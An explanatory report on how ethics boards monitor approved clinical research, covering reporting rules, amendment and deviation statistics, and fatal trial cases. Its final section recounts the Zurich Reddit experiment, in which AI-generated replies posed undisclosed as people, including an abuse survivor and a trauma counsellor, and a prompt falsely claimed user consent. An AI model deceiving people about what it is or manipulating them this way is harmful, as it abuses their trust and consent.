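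The first part of the test also depends on what the researchers wrote down beforehand. If a protocol lists many possible harms, fewer events will count as unexpected. But a harm can be mentioned and still be unexpected. TeGenero's application for the TGN1412 trial mentioned a cytokine reaction, but the reaction that occurred would still count as unexpected because it was far more severe and frequent than the documents suggested.

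OHRP recommends that researchers tell the board about an unanticipated problem within one week of learning of it if it is also a serious adverse event, such as death, a threat to life, a hospital stay or lasting disability. They should report other unanticipated problems to the board within two weeks. The institution's officials, the funding agency and OHRP should receive a report within a month after the board does. A preliminary report can meet these deadlines if the details take longer. The board or its delegate then considers whether the study still meets the criteria for approval.

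Trials run at many hospitals complicate this, because a researcher in Boston may receive reports about patients in Denver whom she has never examined. OHRP found that such reports often contain too little information for a local board to judge, and called routine distribution of individual cases "neither useful nor necessary". It recommends that a central monitor analyse the cases and pass on only those that meet the test.

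The FDA has recently moved in the other direction for trials under an investigational new drug application (IND), which lets a sponsor test an unapproved drug in people. Sponsors of these trials send researchers IND safety reports about serious, unexpected reactions and other significant new risks. In its final guidance, *Investigator Responsibilities* (2025), the FDA regards information that meets the criteria for these reports as an unanticipated problem, so researchers must forward it to the board. NIH's *Guidance on submitting IND safety reports to the IRB* already instructs researchers at the National Institutes of Health to submit all of them.

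The University of California system objected in April 2026. Its Office of the President argued in *UC Comments on FDA Guidance Document* (2026) that researchers receive large numbers of these reports, that many do not describe an unanticipated problem, and that boards would struggle to find the important ones. It asked the FDA to restore the earlier requirement that an event also suggest an increased risk requiring a change to the protocol, the consent form or other safeguards.

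That filter is stricter than OHRP's test. OHRP holds that an event which is serious, unexpected and possibly related to the research always suggests a greater risk than previously recognised and warrants considering a change, but its definition doesn't require that a change be needed. Most IND safety reports about a serious, unexpected reaction would therefore probably pass OHRP's test too. The university's point about the workload is better supported, since OHRP had already concluded that local boards can do little with single cases from elsewhere. Sending boards more reports makes it less likely that a researcher or sponsor will wrongly withhold one, but it doesn't give a board the combined data that would show a pattern.

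### One trial over a year

In an invented example, a drug company sponsors a trial of a tablet for rheumatoid arthritis. A federal grant pays part of the cost, and one hospital plans to enrol 60 people. The board approves the trial on 1 March for one year. Participants take the tablet each morning and have a blood test every four weeks to check their livers. The consent form warns of mild rises in liver enzymes, a sign of irritation that usually passes.

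| Event | Who tells whom, and how fast | May work continue? |
|---|---|---|
| **June:** the lead researcher wants to move the tablet to the evening | She gets the sponsor's agreement and the board's approval before changing anything | Yes, on the morning schedule |
| **August:** she learns that a participant missed a liver test | She tells the sponsor and, under the FDA's draft, the board when she identifies the deviation | Yes; the participant has the test as soon as possible |
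| **October:** a participant goes into hospital with severe liver injury | She tells the sponsor immediately and the board within a week. The sponsor tells the FDA within 15 days of deciding that the event qualifies, or within 7 days of hearing of it if it is life-threatening. The institution tells the funding agency and OHRP within a month of the board's receiving her report | The trial doesn't stop automatically, but nobody new enrols until the board approves a corrected consent form |
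| **The same evening:** she tells all participants to stop the tablet | She acts first, then tells the sponsor and the board by the hospital's deadline | Safety checks continue without the tablet |
| **February:** renewal is due | She sends the progress report early enough for the board to decide by 1 March | Yes, if the board renews in time |

In June, the researcher wants to move the tablet from morning to dinner. Several people feel sick after taking it, and she thinks it would be easier to tolerate with food. Nausea is not an immediate hazard, so she has to wait for approval. Whether an expedited reviewer can approve the change depends on the drug. If food greatly increases the amount that reaches the blood, taking the tablet with dinner amounts to a higher dose, and the full board should consider it. The board approves the change in July, and the approval still expires on 1 March.

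The sponsor's monitor finds the missed test during a routine visit. The test was the trial's main protection against liver damage, so the FDA's draft would class missing it as an important deviation. Doing the test two days late probably would not have counted as one. A single missed test is unlikely to be serious or continuing non-compliance if a later test is normal. If the clinic keeps missing tests, the board may decide that this is serious or continuing non-compliance, and the institution must then report it to the government as well.

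The liver injury in October meets all three parts of OHRP's test. It is unexpectedly severe, because the documents mentioned only mild enzyme rises. The tablet may be responsible, because the patient has no other obvious cause of liver disease. The event is also serious. The researcher stops the tablet for that patient at once. The report doesn't automatically suspend the trial, but the board can suspend it while it finds out more.

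She then has to decide what to do about the other participants, who are due to take the tablet that evening. The next board meeting is two weeks away. She has one case and no proof, but the hazard is apparent and immediate, so she phones them all and tells them to stop. The exception doesn't allow her to restart the trial a week later at a lower dose she has chosen herself. She sends the board an amendment that adds fortnightly blood tests and a lower threshold for stopping the tablet, along with a new consent form that describes the injury. The full board approves these in November, and participants who still want to continue after hearing about the risk start again.

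By February she has enrolled 44 people, and 7 of them have withdrawn. Her progress report lists two amendments, one important deviation and one unanticipated problem. The board has already seen each of these separately and must now decide whether the trial as a whole still meets the criteria. It renews the approval for six months instead of a year and asks the hospital's audit office to confirm that the clinic is doing the fortnightly tests. If she had sent the report too late for the February meeting, the approval would have lapsed for nine days before the next meeting on 10 March. During that time she could not have enrolled anyone, and participants could have kept taking the tablet only if stopping it was against their interests.

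### Europe and the Declaration of Helsinki

In the European Union, the sponsor would have had to do more of the reporting. Under the Clinical Trials Regulation of 2014, a sponsor must notify the countries concerned of a serious breach within seven days of learning of it. A breach of the protocol or the regulation is serious if it is likely to significantly affect participants' safety and rights or the reliability of the data. Missing one blood test might not qualify, but a clinic's decision to stop doing the tests would. The October phone calls would count as an urgent safety measure, which the sponsor and researcher may take at once, and the sponsor would again have seven days to notify the countries.

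European authorisation does not expire every year, so a trial that is going to plan can continue without a yearly vote, and a forgotten renewal form cannot halt it. The sponsor must still submit an annual safety report on the drug and get approval before making a substantial change to the trial. European sponsors also have firmer deadlines for reporting problems than the American guidance sets for researchers.

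The Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association last revised in October 2024, requires that an ethics committee have the right to monitor ongoing research, recommend changes, suspend it and withdraw approval. Where monitoring is necessary, researchers must give information to the committee or to a competent safety monitoring body, especially about serious adverse events. They may not amend the protocol without the committee's approval, and they must send it a final report when the research ends. The declaration doesn't set an interval for reviews or a deadline for reports, and it has legal force only where a country's law adopts it.

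## How often do approved studies depart from the plan, and does the board find out?

Researchers can depart from an approved protocol with the board's permission, through an amendment, or without it, which is a deviation. Amendment requests stay on file and can be counted later, but deviations are recorded only if someone notices and reports them. A low count of deviations can therefore mean either that few occurred or that few were noticed and reported.

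### How often protocols change

The best recent figures come from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, which collects data from drug companies. *New Benchmarks on Protocol Amendment Practices, Trends and their Impact on Clinical Trial Performance* (Getz, Smith and colleagues, 2024) analysed 950 protocols and 2,188 amendments from 16 drug companies and contract research organisations. It found that 76% of the protocols had at least one amendment, up from 57% in the centre's 2015 study, and that the average number of amendments per protocol had risen from 2.1 to 3.3. The newer average probably leaves out protocols that never changed, because 2,188 amendments across all 950 protocols would average 2.3.

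The centre counts only substantial amendments, which CenterWatch's *Protocol Amendments Continue to Increase, Report Shows* describes as changes that need both approval and fresh consent from participants. Ken Getz, the centre's director, gave the figures by phase at a meeting of the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a partnership that the FDA and Duke University founded. The slides, CTTI's *The State of Clinical Trials* (2025), show that 67% of phase I protocols, usually small early tests of safety, had a substantial amendment. The share was 89% in phase II, where researchers look for signs that a drug works, and 82% in phase III, the large trials on which regulators mostly rely.

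Publicly funded trials change often too. Mott, Fitzmaurice and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials*, examined the 100 most recent trials in two journals of the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research and found that 90 had changed their methods after ethical approval. They counted 846 changes, or about 8.5 per trial, but this average can't be compared with the Tufts one because a single amendment can contain several changes. Of the changes they could date, 45% came within a year of approval.

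*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), which accompanies an international guideline on what trial protocols should contain, cites lower counts, from studies in which 34% to 59% of trials changed the protocol that an ethics committee had first approved. The gap is probably due partly to differences in what each research team counted as a change.

The Tufts researchers also judge whether better planning could have prevented an amendment. As Mott and colleagues summarise the scheme, an amendment is completely avoidable if it results from a flaw or inconsistency in the protocol, somewhat avoidable if it results from poor recruitment or investigators' feedback, and unavoidable if it results from new evidence, manufacturing or a regulator's demands. In the 2015 study, 45% of amendments were avoidable, according to Pharmaceutical Outsourcing's *Diagnosing Protocol Amendment Experience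 to Drive Clinical Trial Performance*. In the newer data, the researchers classed 77% as unavoidable, leaving 23% as avoidable.

The comparison doesn't establish that drug companies have become better at planning, though they may have. Protocols running during the COVID-19 pandemic had significantly more amendments, and nobody could have planned for the pandemic. One of the most common reasons for an amendment was a change in the study's strategy, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a company should have settled its strategy earlier.

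Mott and colleagues did not assess whether the changes were avoidable, but their data suggest that many approved protocols were unclear or unrealistic. The most common type of change was a clarification of something the protocol already covered (348 of 846). Trial documents gave a reason for only 204 changes. Of these, 18 followed feedback from the hospitals running the trial, 14 corrected errors and 9 dealt with incorrect assumptions. New safety data prompted five, and an ethics committee's request prompted two. The count excludes improvements that committees asked for before approval, which may have been many, but afterwards committees seem mostly to have approved changes that others proposed.

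Ethics committees approve many amendments. Mott and colleagues cite figures from the Health Research Authority, which oversees ethics committees in England, showing that its 64 committees reviewed 7,175 substantial amendments in 2021/22, compared with 2,674 new studies. In the 2024 Tufts data, the last approval came an average of 260 days after someone identified the need for an amendment. Hospitals in the same trial also worked from different versions of the protocol for an average of 215 days. During that time, the same procedure could follow the protocol at one hospital and deviate from it at another.

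The board finds out about amendments because researchers need its approval to make them. But fewer than half of the changes that Mott and colleagues found appeared in the trial's entry on a public registry, so the public often doesn't learn of them.

### Deviations per trial

Counts of deviations are newer and weaker evidence. *Benchmarking Protocol Deviations and Their Variation by Major Disease Categories* (Getz, Smith and colleagues, 2022) analysed 187 protocols from nearly two dozen companies. Phase II trials averaged 75 deviations and phase III trials averaged 119. The deviations involved nearly a third of participants, and more than 40% in cancer trials. The protocols received final approval between 2013 and 2018, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Quantifying Protocol Deviation Experience by Clinical Phase*.

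The number of deviations seems to be rising. The slides from CTTI give an average of 104 per pivotal trial (the kind a company uses to support a licence application) in 2015 and 119 in 2020. In January 2026 an interviewer told Getz that the average had more than doubled (Clinical Leader's *Endpoints, Procedures, And Deviations Are On The Rise* (2026)). The 2025 figure in the slides is an estimate. Getz also said in the interview that companies had historically not recorded deviations well, so better record-keeping could account for some of the increase. Protocols have also become more demanding, with more procedures that somebody can miss. The average phase III protocol had 187 in 2015 and 301 in 2025.

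The totals are hard to interpret even without a trend, because they don't show how serious the deviations were. A trial with 119 deviations could have 119 late visits or dozens of wrong doses. Boston University's reviewers, who look for departures from the protocol in areas such as consent, eligibility and safety monitoring, found an average of just over 1.5 per review from 2017 to 2025 (Boston University, 2026). That average isn't directly comparable with the Tufts totals, because the university reviews its own studies, often by sampling records, while the Tufts totals cover whole trials that may run at a hundred hospitals.

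### Serious harm in the Veterans Affairs audits

A board needs to know about harm more urgently than about late visits. *Protecting human subjects participating in research* (Tsan and Puglisi, 2023) analysed audits from 2010 to 2021 at 107 research facilities of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans. Compliance officers at each facility checked all consent documents every year and audited each study once every three years, using the department's standard checklists. Among other things, they recorded, in the same way throughout, how many local adverse events the review board had judged to be serious, unanticipated, and related or probably related to the research.

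| Year | Protocols audited | Events | Events per 100 protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2,102 | 25 | 1.19 |
| 2011 | 3,558 | 43 | 1.21 |
| 2012 | 4,249 | 17 | 0.40 |
| 2013 | 3,834 | 29 | 0.76 |
| 2014 | 4,183 | 13 | 0.31 |
| 2015 | 3,980 | 45 | 1.13 |
| 2016 | 3,801 | 15 | 0.39 |
| 2017 | 3,573 | 13 | 0.36 |
| 2018 | 3,564 | 39 | 1.09 |
| 2019 | 3,569 | 15 | 0.42 |
| 2020 | 3,348 | 18 | 0.54 |
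| 2021 | 3,540 | 13 | 0.37 |

Tsan and Puglisi report a statistically significant downward trend and a fall of 70% between the first year and the last. The rate fell overall, but the 70% depends on which years are compared. The rate was back near its starting level in 2015 and again in 2018, and it was slightly higher in 2021 than in 2014. A few troubled trials could cause a peak, because there were so few events and the audits counted events instead of studies. Four of the events between 2010 and 2020 were deaths.

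By contrast, auditors found that consent was missing or unsigned for 0.36% of the documents they checked in 2012, 0.03% in 2016 and 0.39% in 2021. Tsan and Puglisi conclude that none of their measures deteriorated, because the first and last figures are close, but this rate rose about twelvefold between 2016 and 2021. They also found only four studies that had run without board approval, all before 2013, and very few that had continued after their approval lapsed.

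They conclude from these figures that the department's protections appeared effective. The low rates are reassuring, but they can't show that the review boards caused them, because there was no comparison group of similar studies without review. The Common Rule mostly forbids such a group, and Tsan and Puglisi say it might be unethical.

The boards also decided which events counted. If they became stricter about calling an event "unanticipated", or researchers sent them fewer reports, the rate would fall even if participants were no safer. The rate also depends on the mix of research. Tsan and Puglisi acknowledge that institutions with more high-risk studies might look worse on this measure. By the same reasoning, a department that moved towards lower-risk studies would appear to improve.

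Compliance is also hard to infer from this measure. The TGN1412 trial would have added six events to such a count, even though its staff had followed the approved protocol.

### Who is looking

A hospital in Mumbai illustrates how much the number of reported deviations depends on monitoring. *An Audit of Protocol Deviations Submitted to an Institutional Ethics Committee* (Jalgaonkar, Bhide and colleagues, 2016) covers the deviation reports that the hospital's two ethics committees received between January 2011 and August 2014. The committees were overseeing 1,387 studies but received reports from only 73, with 447 deviations in all. The 126 studies sponsored by drug companies accounted for 402 of the deviations.

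The auditors classed 323 deviations as major. These included all deviations involving safety, consent or eligibility, and procedural deviations that affected participants' well-being or the data, or that delayed a follow-up visit by more than a week. Company trials reported 281 of the major deviations, studies started by the hospital's own investigators reported 36, and dissertations and government-funded studies reported three each. The audit gives the companies' share of major deviations as 70%, but that is the proportion of company deviations that were major. The companies' share was 87% (281 of 323).

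Jalgaonkar and colleagues suggest that company trials had by far the highest numbers because they were monitored most closely, not because they were run worst. Sponsors send monitors to check the records, which didn't happen for dissertations or investigators' own studies. The timing of the reports supports this explanation. Most reports did not say when the deviation had happened, but among those that did, the median delay was 94 days. Company reports tended to arrive in bunches, which suggests that researchers sent them after the sponsor's monitor had visited. Dissertations made up 59% of all the studies but produced only five reported deviations, four of which the committee found itself while reading completion reports.

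A later study at the same hospital had similar findings. *Academic Clinical Trials Submitted to an Institutional Ethics Committee* (Shetty, Aithal and colleagues, 2024) examined 34 academic trials from 2015 to 2021, of which the committee had approved 19. None had reported a deviation or a serious adverse event. When the committee monitored two of them, it found problems with consent forms and participants' records, such as a missing witness signature for someone who could not read.

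Monitoring may not explain the whole gap. Company trials probably have more visits and tests, so there are more chances to deviate, and the auditors could not tell whether the studies that reported no deviations had none or had failed to report them. But a committee that used its own files to choose which studies to worry about would have started with the ones other people were already checking.

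Telling a committee about a deviation didn't always lead to a remedy either. The committees acknowledged all 447 reports and made their own recommendations in 18 cases. For major deviations, researchers most often counselled the participant (85 of 323) or promised to be more careful (70). In 43 cases they took no corrective action or only told the sponsor. Deviations recurred in nearly all the studies after researchers had said how they would address them.

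### What site visits find

Site visits give a more independent picture, because monitors can compare consent forms and medical records with what the researchers reported. Visits are expensive, so many trial teams try to work out remotely which hospitals need one. The TEMPER study, reported in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018), tested whether this works in three large cancer trials run by a unit at University College London.

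Staff at the unit watched for "triggers", such as overdue forms, unanswered questions about data, or an unusually high or low rate of serious adverse events. The trial teams met every few months to choose hospitals to visit, usually those with the highest trigger scores. For each hospital chosen, a computer program proposed a low-scoring one with a similar number of patients and a similar length of time in the trial. Monitors then visited both, normally within four weeks of each other, and made the same planned checks. The hospitals were not told about TEMPER.

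The monitors graded a finding as critical if it could seriously affect patients' rights or safety or cast doubt on key data, and as major if its potential effects were less serious. An independent committee reviewed the grades without knowing which type of visit each report came from. The main measure was the share of visits with at least one major or critical finding that the unit did not already know about.

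The researchers designed the study to detect a gap of 30 percentage points, for example between 70% and 40%. Across 42 pairs of visits between 2013 and 2016, the share was 88.1% at the hospitals with triggers and 81.0% at the others, a difference of 7.1 points (95% confidence interval −8.3 to 22.5). On this measure, the triggers did not reliably separate the hospitals with problems from the rest.

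Many findings were about hospitals that had been slow to ask participants to sign a new consent form after an update, typically about side effects. The independent committee considered these updates mostly minor and, before anyone had looked at the results, recommended a second analysis that left out the late consent forms. In that analysis, monitors found something important at 85.7% of the hospitals flagged by the triggers and 59.5% of those that had given the unit little cause for concern. The difference was clear, so the triggers had some value, but most of the hospitals they did not flag also had important findings.

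Across all 94 visits, including 10 to hospitals that had recruited many patients, most of these findings concerned consent paperwork, but monitors also recorded 25 major findings of unreported serious adverse events or other notable events. Stenning and colleagues found nothing that undermined any trial's results or suggested a safety problem across a whole trial. TEMPER measured only what the trials unit had missed, but an ethics committee usually has less information about a hospital than the unit running the trial, so it would probably have missed at least as much.

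*Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* (von Niederhäusern, Orleth and colleagues, 2017), from Basel, Switzerland, reviewed 214 monitoring visits to 43 studies between 2012 and 2014. The monitors documented 2,961 findings, nearly 14 per visit. Of these, 46.2% were administrative problems, such as a missing CV, and 49.1% concerned patients' rights, including consent forms with wrong signatures or dates. Only 32 findings, or 1.1%, concerned patient safety.

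This figure is low partly because of how the findings were categorised. The Basel team classed enrolling an ineligible patient as a patients' rights issue, although eligibility criteria often exist to keep out people whom the treatment could harm. Nine of the 43 studies had at least one safety finding, and problems that staff fixed during the visit often went unrecorded.

The same unit's monitors visited both company and academic studies in Basel, and the company studies tended to have fewer findings, the reverse of the pattern in Mumbai's self-reported deviations. This is what one would expect if Mumbai's company trials were better monitored rather than worse run, but the evidence is weak because Basel had only three company studies and the researchers judged the pattern by eye from graphs.

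Site monitors in Uganda found more serious problems. *Research site monitoring for compliance with ethics regulatory standards* (Ochieng, Ecuru and colleagues, 2013) reviews 28 reports of site visits made between 2007 and 2010, covering 40 studies. Teams of usually three people made the visits for national bodies, mainly the Uganda National Council for Science and Technology, and not for the local committees that approve studies. They read documents, interviewed staff and participants, and watched how the sites worked.

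Ochieng and colleagues used only complete reports, from about 50 monitored projects in Uganda. A quarter of the reports described research that had continued after its approval expired, a quarter described unapproved studies or unapproved changes to the protocol, and 36% described cases where researchers had not obtained consent or could not prove that they had. Of 21 studies that had to report serious adverse events to the authorities, eight had not done so and two had reported late. Because the sample was limited to these reports, the percentages may not be typical of Ugandan research at the time, and are even less likely to be typical of it today.

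The local committees had approved some of what the visitors criticised. Many of the studies that gave participants too little for their time, meals or travel had approval for those amounts, so comparing them with their protocols would have found nothing wrong.

### Too few reports and too many

Boards can fail to learn about harm because nobody tells them. This happened in the cases in Uganda and TEMPER, and also in the gene-therapy trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died in 1999, where researchers had not promptly reported earlier participants' serious reactions. Researchers may conceal problems, but Jalgaonkar and colleagues suggest that many, especially students, don't recognise a deviation or know that they should report it. In TEMPER, Stenning and colleagues found fewer problems at hospitals where the research nurse handled more of the trial's tasks, and they think overstretched lead investigators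 may be part of the explanation.

Boards can also receive too many reports. This happens mostly in large drug trials, where boards are sent many single-case reports from other hospitals. OHRP found that local boards could seldom judge these reports. According to CTTI, the average phase III trial in 2025 had 106 sites, so a report of one patient's reaction could go to as many as 106 boards. Researchers still have a reason to send these reports, because forwarding one takes a few minutes and withholding an important one could get them into serious trouble.

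OHRP's three-part test and its preference for a central monitor were attempts to reduce the number of reports sent to boards. In January 2009 the FDA issued similar guidance. It warned that large numbers of individual, unanalysed reports were hindering boards, and explained that a single event usually can't show that a drug is more dangerous than expected. One case may be enough if the event is rare and strongly associated with drugs, such as severe liver injury. For most other events, the FDA thought the sponsor was usually in the best position to compare rates across the trial, and let researchers rely on the sponsor's assessment.

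This makes sense because the sponsor is often the only party with all the data, but it also lets the company that hopes to sell the drug decide what to tell boards. A data monitoring committee can reduce that conflict of interest in trials that have one. The FDA's 2025 guidance relies less on the sponsor's judgement but could flood boards with reports again.

Neither approach does much about unreported problems in a dissertation or an investigator's own study at one hospital. Often no sponsor collects the events, no monitor visits and no data committee meets, so unless the researcher reports a problem, the board would have to check for itself. Von Niederhäusern and colleagues cite estimates of the cost of a monitoring visit from $800 in 1991 to $1,500 in 2009, a large sum for a student project. Ochieng and colleagues argue that small teams can make visits affordable even in a poor country,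 but Uganda's committees had seldom tried. Of the country's 14 accredited committees, four said that they monitored approved studies on site, and only one had records of it at the national council.

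## What went wrong in studies that had been approved or reviewed?

Jesse Gelsinger, Ellen Roche and a man in the French city of Rennes died in studies that review boards had approved. In a study that a University of Zurich committee had reviewed, Reddit users spent months arguing with AI systems they mistook for people. The Tuskegee syphilis study had no ethics review when it began, and the panel that examined it 37 years later let it continue.

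The evidence about these cases varies in strength. Regulators and official inspectors made findings in some. Other claims come from a legal settlement in which nobody admitted fault, and one of the most serious claims about the Zurich study is still an allegation.

### Jesse Gelsinger, University of Pennsylvania, 1999

Gelsinger was 18 and had a partial form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited disorder in which the liver cannot clear ammonia from the blood properly. He controlled it with drugs and a low-protein diet. The trial he joined tested whether a modified cold virus could safely carry a working copy of the missing gene into the liver. Small groups of volunteers received increasing doses, and Gelsinger was in the highest-dose group. Researchers infused the virus on 13 September 1999. His immune system reacted violently, his organs failed, and he died four days later.

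The university's review board, the FDA and an NIH committee that examined gene-transfer experiments had all reviewed the trial in advance. The plan they accepted set two limits that mattered later. It excluded people with too much ammonia in their blood, and it required the researchers to halt the trial after a severe liver reaction until they had consulted the FDA.

After Gelsinger's death, FDA inspectors concluded that the team had broken the protocol's rules on when to halt the study and how high a volunteer's ammonia level could be. Earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions severe enough to require a halt, but the researchers had continued without promptly telling the agency. Gelsinger's ammonia level was above the limit shortly before his infusion. The researchers maintained that the limit applied at enrollment, when he had met it. If the protocol was ambiguous on this point, the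 reviewers could have caught the problem by asking on which day the limit applied.

The consent form had also changed. A version that the NIH committee saw mentioned that monkeys had died after a similar treatment, but the form Gelsinger signed left this out. The monkeys had received much higher doses, so their deaths did not show that the trial was too dangerous to run. Still, a volunteer with a manageable illness, who could expect no lasting benefit, might want to know about them.

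The research team knew about the earlier liver reactions, but it is less certain what the team told the board. In 2005, when the US Justice Department settled civil claims over the study, it alleged that reports to the FDA, NIH and the review boards had misrepresented the clinical findings, and that the trial should have ended because of its toxic effects. The University of Pennsylvania and a partner hospital, Children's National Medical Center in Washington, together paid about $1 million. The institutions and the researchers maintained that they had acted lawfully, and no court decided the question.

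The stopping rule was the safeguard most directly connected to Gelsinger's death. If the researchers had followed it, they would have paused the trial before his infusion, and the FDA would have seen the liver results. The pause might have saved him, but the FDA might also have let the trial resume. The liver results did not clearly predict the body-wide immune reaction that killed him, and another volunteer had received the same dose without serious harm.

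Tsan and Puglisi assign the blame more widely, attributing both Gelsinger's death and Roche's to "egregious noncompliance" by the investigators, the boards and the institutions. This claim appears in the introduction to their audit study and relies on earlier accounts, so it is an informed judgement and not one of their results.

### Ellen Roche, Johns Hopkins University, 2001

Roche was a healthy 24-year-old who worked as a technician at the university's asthma centre. Researchers there wanted to learn how healthy lungs resist the airway narrowing that occurs in asthma. They planned to have volunteers inhale hexamethonium, which blocks certain nerve signals, and then measure how the volunteers' airways responded to an irritant. Doctors had used hexamethonium as a blood pressure drug in the 1950s, but it was no longer an approved medicine in the United States, and the FDA had never approved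 it for inhalation.

The board approved the study in 2000. The evidence that people could safely inhale hexamethonium came from a few small published studies that included about 20 people in total. The lead researcher had searched PubMed, an index of medical articles whose records then went back only to 1966, and had consulted textbooks. He missed reports from the 1950s of lung damage in patients who took the drug for high blood pressure.

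The reports would have given the board a reason to ask for more evidence, or at least to insist on a long gap between volunteers. They would not have proved that one inhaled dose could kill a healthy person, because the patients in them were severely ill and many took the drug for a long time. The consent form did not help participants judge the risk either, because it called hexamethonium a medication and did not explain that its approval had been withdrawn.

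The next warning came when the first volunteer developed a cough and shortness of breath that lasted about a week. The lead researcher did not report this to the board before he gave hexamethonium to two more people. The second had no symptoms. Roche, the third, inhaled it on 4 May 2001 and soon began to cough. She went into hospital five days later and died on 2 June.

Johns Hopkins investigated and concluded that hexamethonium had most probably caused Ellen Roche's death. It criticised both the literature search and the failure to report the first volunteer's symptoms. OHRP reached similar conclusions and found wider faults in the university's review boards, which had approved much of its research without discussing each study at a convened meeting. In July 2001 OHRP suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins, then allowed it to resume within days under conditions.

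A report about the cough would probably not have saved Roche on its own. She inhaled the chemical less than two weeks after the first volunteer did, so the researcher could have met even the two-week limit that OHRP later recommended for less serious problems and still dosed her before reporting the cough. Protecting her required a pause in the study, either because the protocol called for one after any unexpected lung symptom or because the researcher decided that a cough after inhaling an unfamiliar chemical needed an explanation.

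Roche's case involved two separate failures, and fixing either could have been enough to protect her. A better literature search might have changed the plan before anyone took part. Pausing the study after the first volunteer would have protected her even under the weak plan the board had approved.

### BIA 10-2474, Rennes, 2016

BIA 10-2474 was an experimental drug from the Portuguese company Bial. It blocks an enzyme that breaks down some of the body's own cannabis-like chemicals, and Bial hoped it would treat conditions such as pain. Biotrial, a contract research company, ran the drug's first human trial in Rennes. France's medicines regulator, the ANSM, and an ethics committee in Brest accepted the plan in the summer of 2015.

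The trial began with single doses and moved on to daily doses for ten days. More than 80 people had taken the drug without serious harm when the next group of eight men began on 6 January 2016. Six took 50 milligrams a day and two took a placebo. The highest daily dose in earlier groups had been 20 milligrams.

On the evening of 10 January, after his fifth dose, one of the six fell ill and went to hospital. The following morning, staff gave the others their next dose. Later that day, as the man's condition became clearer, the company stopped dosing. The man was soon brain-dead and died on 17 January. Doctors admitted the other five men who had taken the drug, and several of them had brain damage.

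The French government's social affairs inspectorate, IGAS, found three major failings. Biotrial had not found out precisely how the man in hospital was doing before it gave the other volunteers another dose. It had not told them properly about his illness, so they could not reconsider whether to continue. And it did not inform the ANSM until 14 January, three days after it stopped the trial. Biotrial disputed the criticism and said it had followed the rules.

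Its position was somewhat reasonable on the evening of 10 January, since nobody had established that the drug had made the man ill, and people in trials can have unrelated illnesses. But the drug was new, the dose was the highest that anyone had taken repeatedly, and the staff had all night to telephone the hospital. Delaying the next dose by a few hours would have disrupted the trial very little.

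Stopping that morning would not have saved the man who died, but it would have spared five men a sixth dose. Nobody can be sure how much injury that would have prevented, because the damage may have begun during the first five doses.

Protecting him would have required someone to question the dose. An expert committee appointed by the ANSM concluded that 50 milligrams was at least ten times the amount needed to block the target enzyme completely, so the extra drug could do little except act on something else in the body. It also criticised the size of the increase from 20 milligrams. At 50 milligrams, the drug most likely caused the injuries by affecting other targets in the brain. As with the TGN1412 trial, the reviewers had accepted a forecast that turned out to be wrong, but in this trial the researchers had data from lower doses that should have prompted them to ask why they needed to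 go higher. The protocol let them raise the dose without a new decision by the ethics committee at each step.

### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment, 2024–25

r/ChangeMyView is a forum on Reddit with about 3.8 million members. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the author's mind, the author awards it a "delta". Researchers from the University of Zurich used the forum to test how persuasive large language models are, without telling anyone there that the replies came from AI.

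#### What the committee reviewed

The Ethics Committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences considered the study in April 2024, as one of four in a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debates about values. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the university said the committee had called this study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules.

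The advice was not binding. The university said that the committee's assessments are recommendations and that the researchers are responsible for carrying out the project. A US board could have made these changes a condition of approval.

The researchers described the review differently, telling the forum's moderators after the experiment that the study was "approved" and giving an approval number, as CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, reported. The number is evidence that the committee handled an application, but it doesn't show what the committee accepted. The moderators also report that the researchers mentioned a provision for group applications, which lets a team apply before it has fully defined each study. If the researchers used it here, the committee may have judged an outline.

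#### What the researchers did

The experiment, which the researchers describe in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, ran from November 2024 to March 2025. Software randomly assigned each suitable new post to one of three types of reply. One type used only the text of the post. Another came from a model the researchers had trained further on past replies that had won deltas. For the personalised type, a separate model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning.

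The system wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winning reply after a random delay of 10 minutes to three hours. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* printed the profiling model's instructions, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and said that the model need not worry about ethics or privacy.

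Counts of the comments differ. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783, while *How Far Did They Go?*, an independent analysis by Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), counts 1,532 in the archive that the moderators released. The AI posed as a male survivor of statutory rape on one account, a trauma counsellor on another and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter on a third. Jaidka and Ahmed found that it claimed some identity in the first person in 42.9% of the archived comments, a category that includes claims to an ordinary profession as well as claims to have suffered abuse.

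The draft reports that 18% of the personalised replies and 17% of the generic ones won deltas, compared with 3% of replies by human users. The margins of error for the two AI figures overlap almost entirely. By this measure, the profiling, among the most intrusive parts of the experiment, made little or no difference.

#### Advice, allegation and defence

The researchers did not follow the committee's advice about the platform's rules. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the researchers acknowledged in their letter to the moderators that they had broken this rule. They apologised but argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking it. They did not inform participants beforehand. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, they contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the study had ended. The moderators told the forum's users on 26 April.

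It is disputed whether the researchers also changed the study without review. The moderators allege that the committee had authorised "values based arguments" and that the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned ones during the experiment without returning to the committee. The project's title is consistent with a plan to use arguments about values, and the draft confirms that the researchers used personalised replies, but neither shows what the application contained or when the method changed. The university's statements to Retraction Watch, 404 Media and The Washington Post do not mention the alleged switch.

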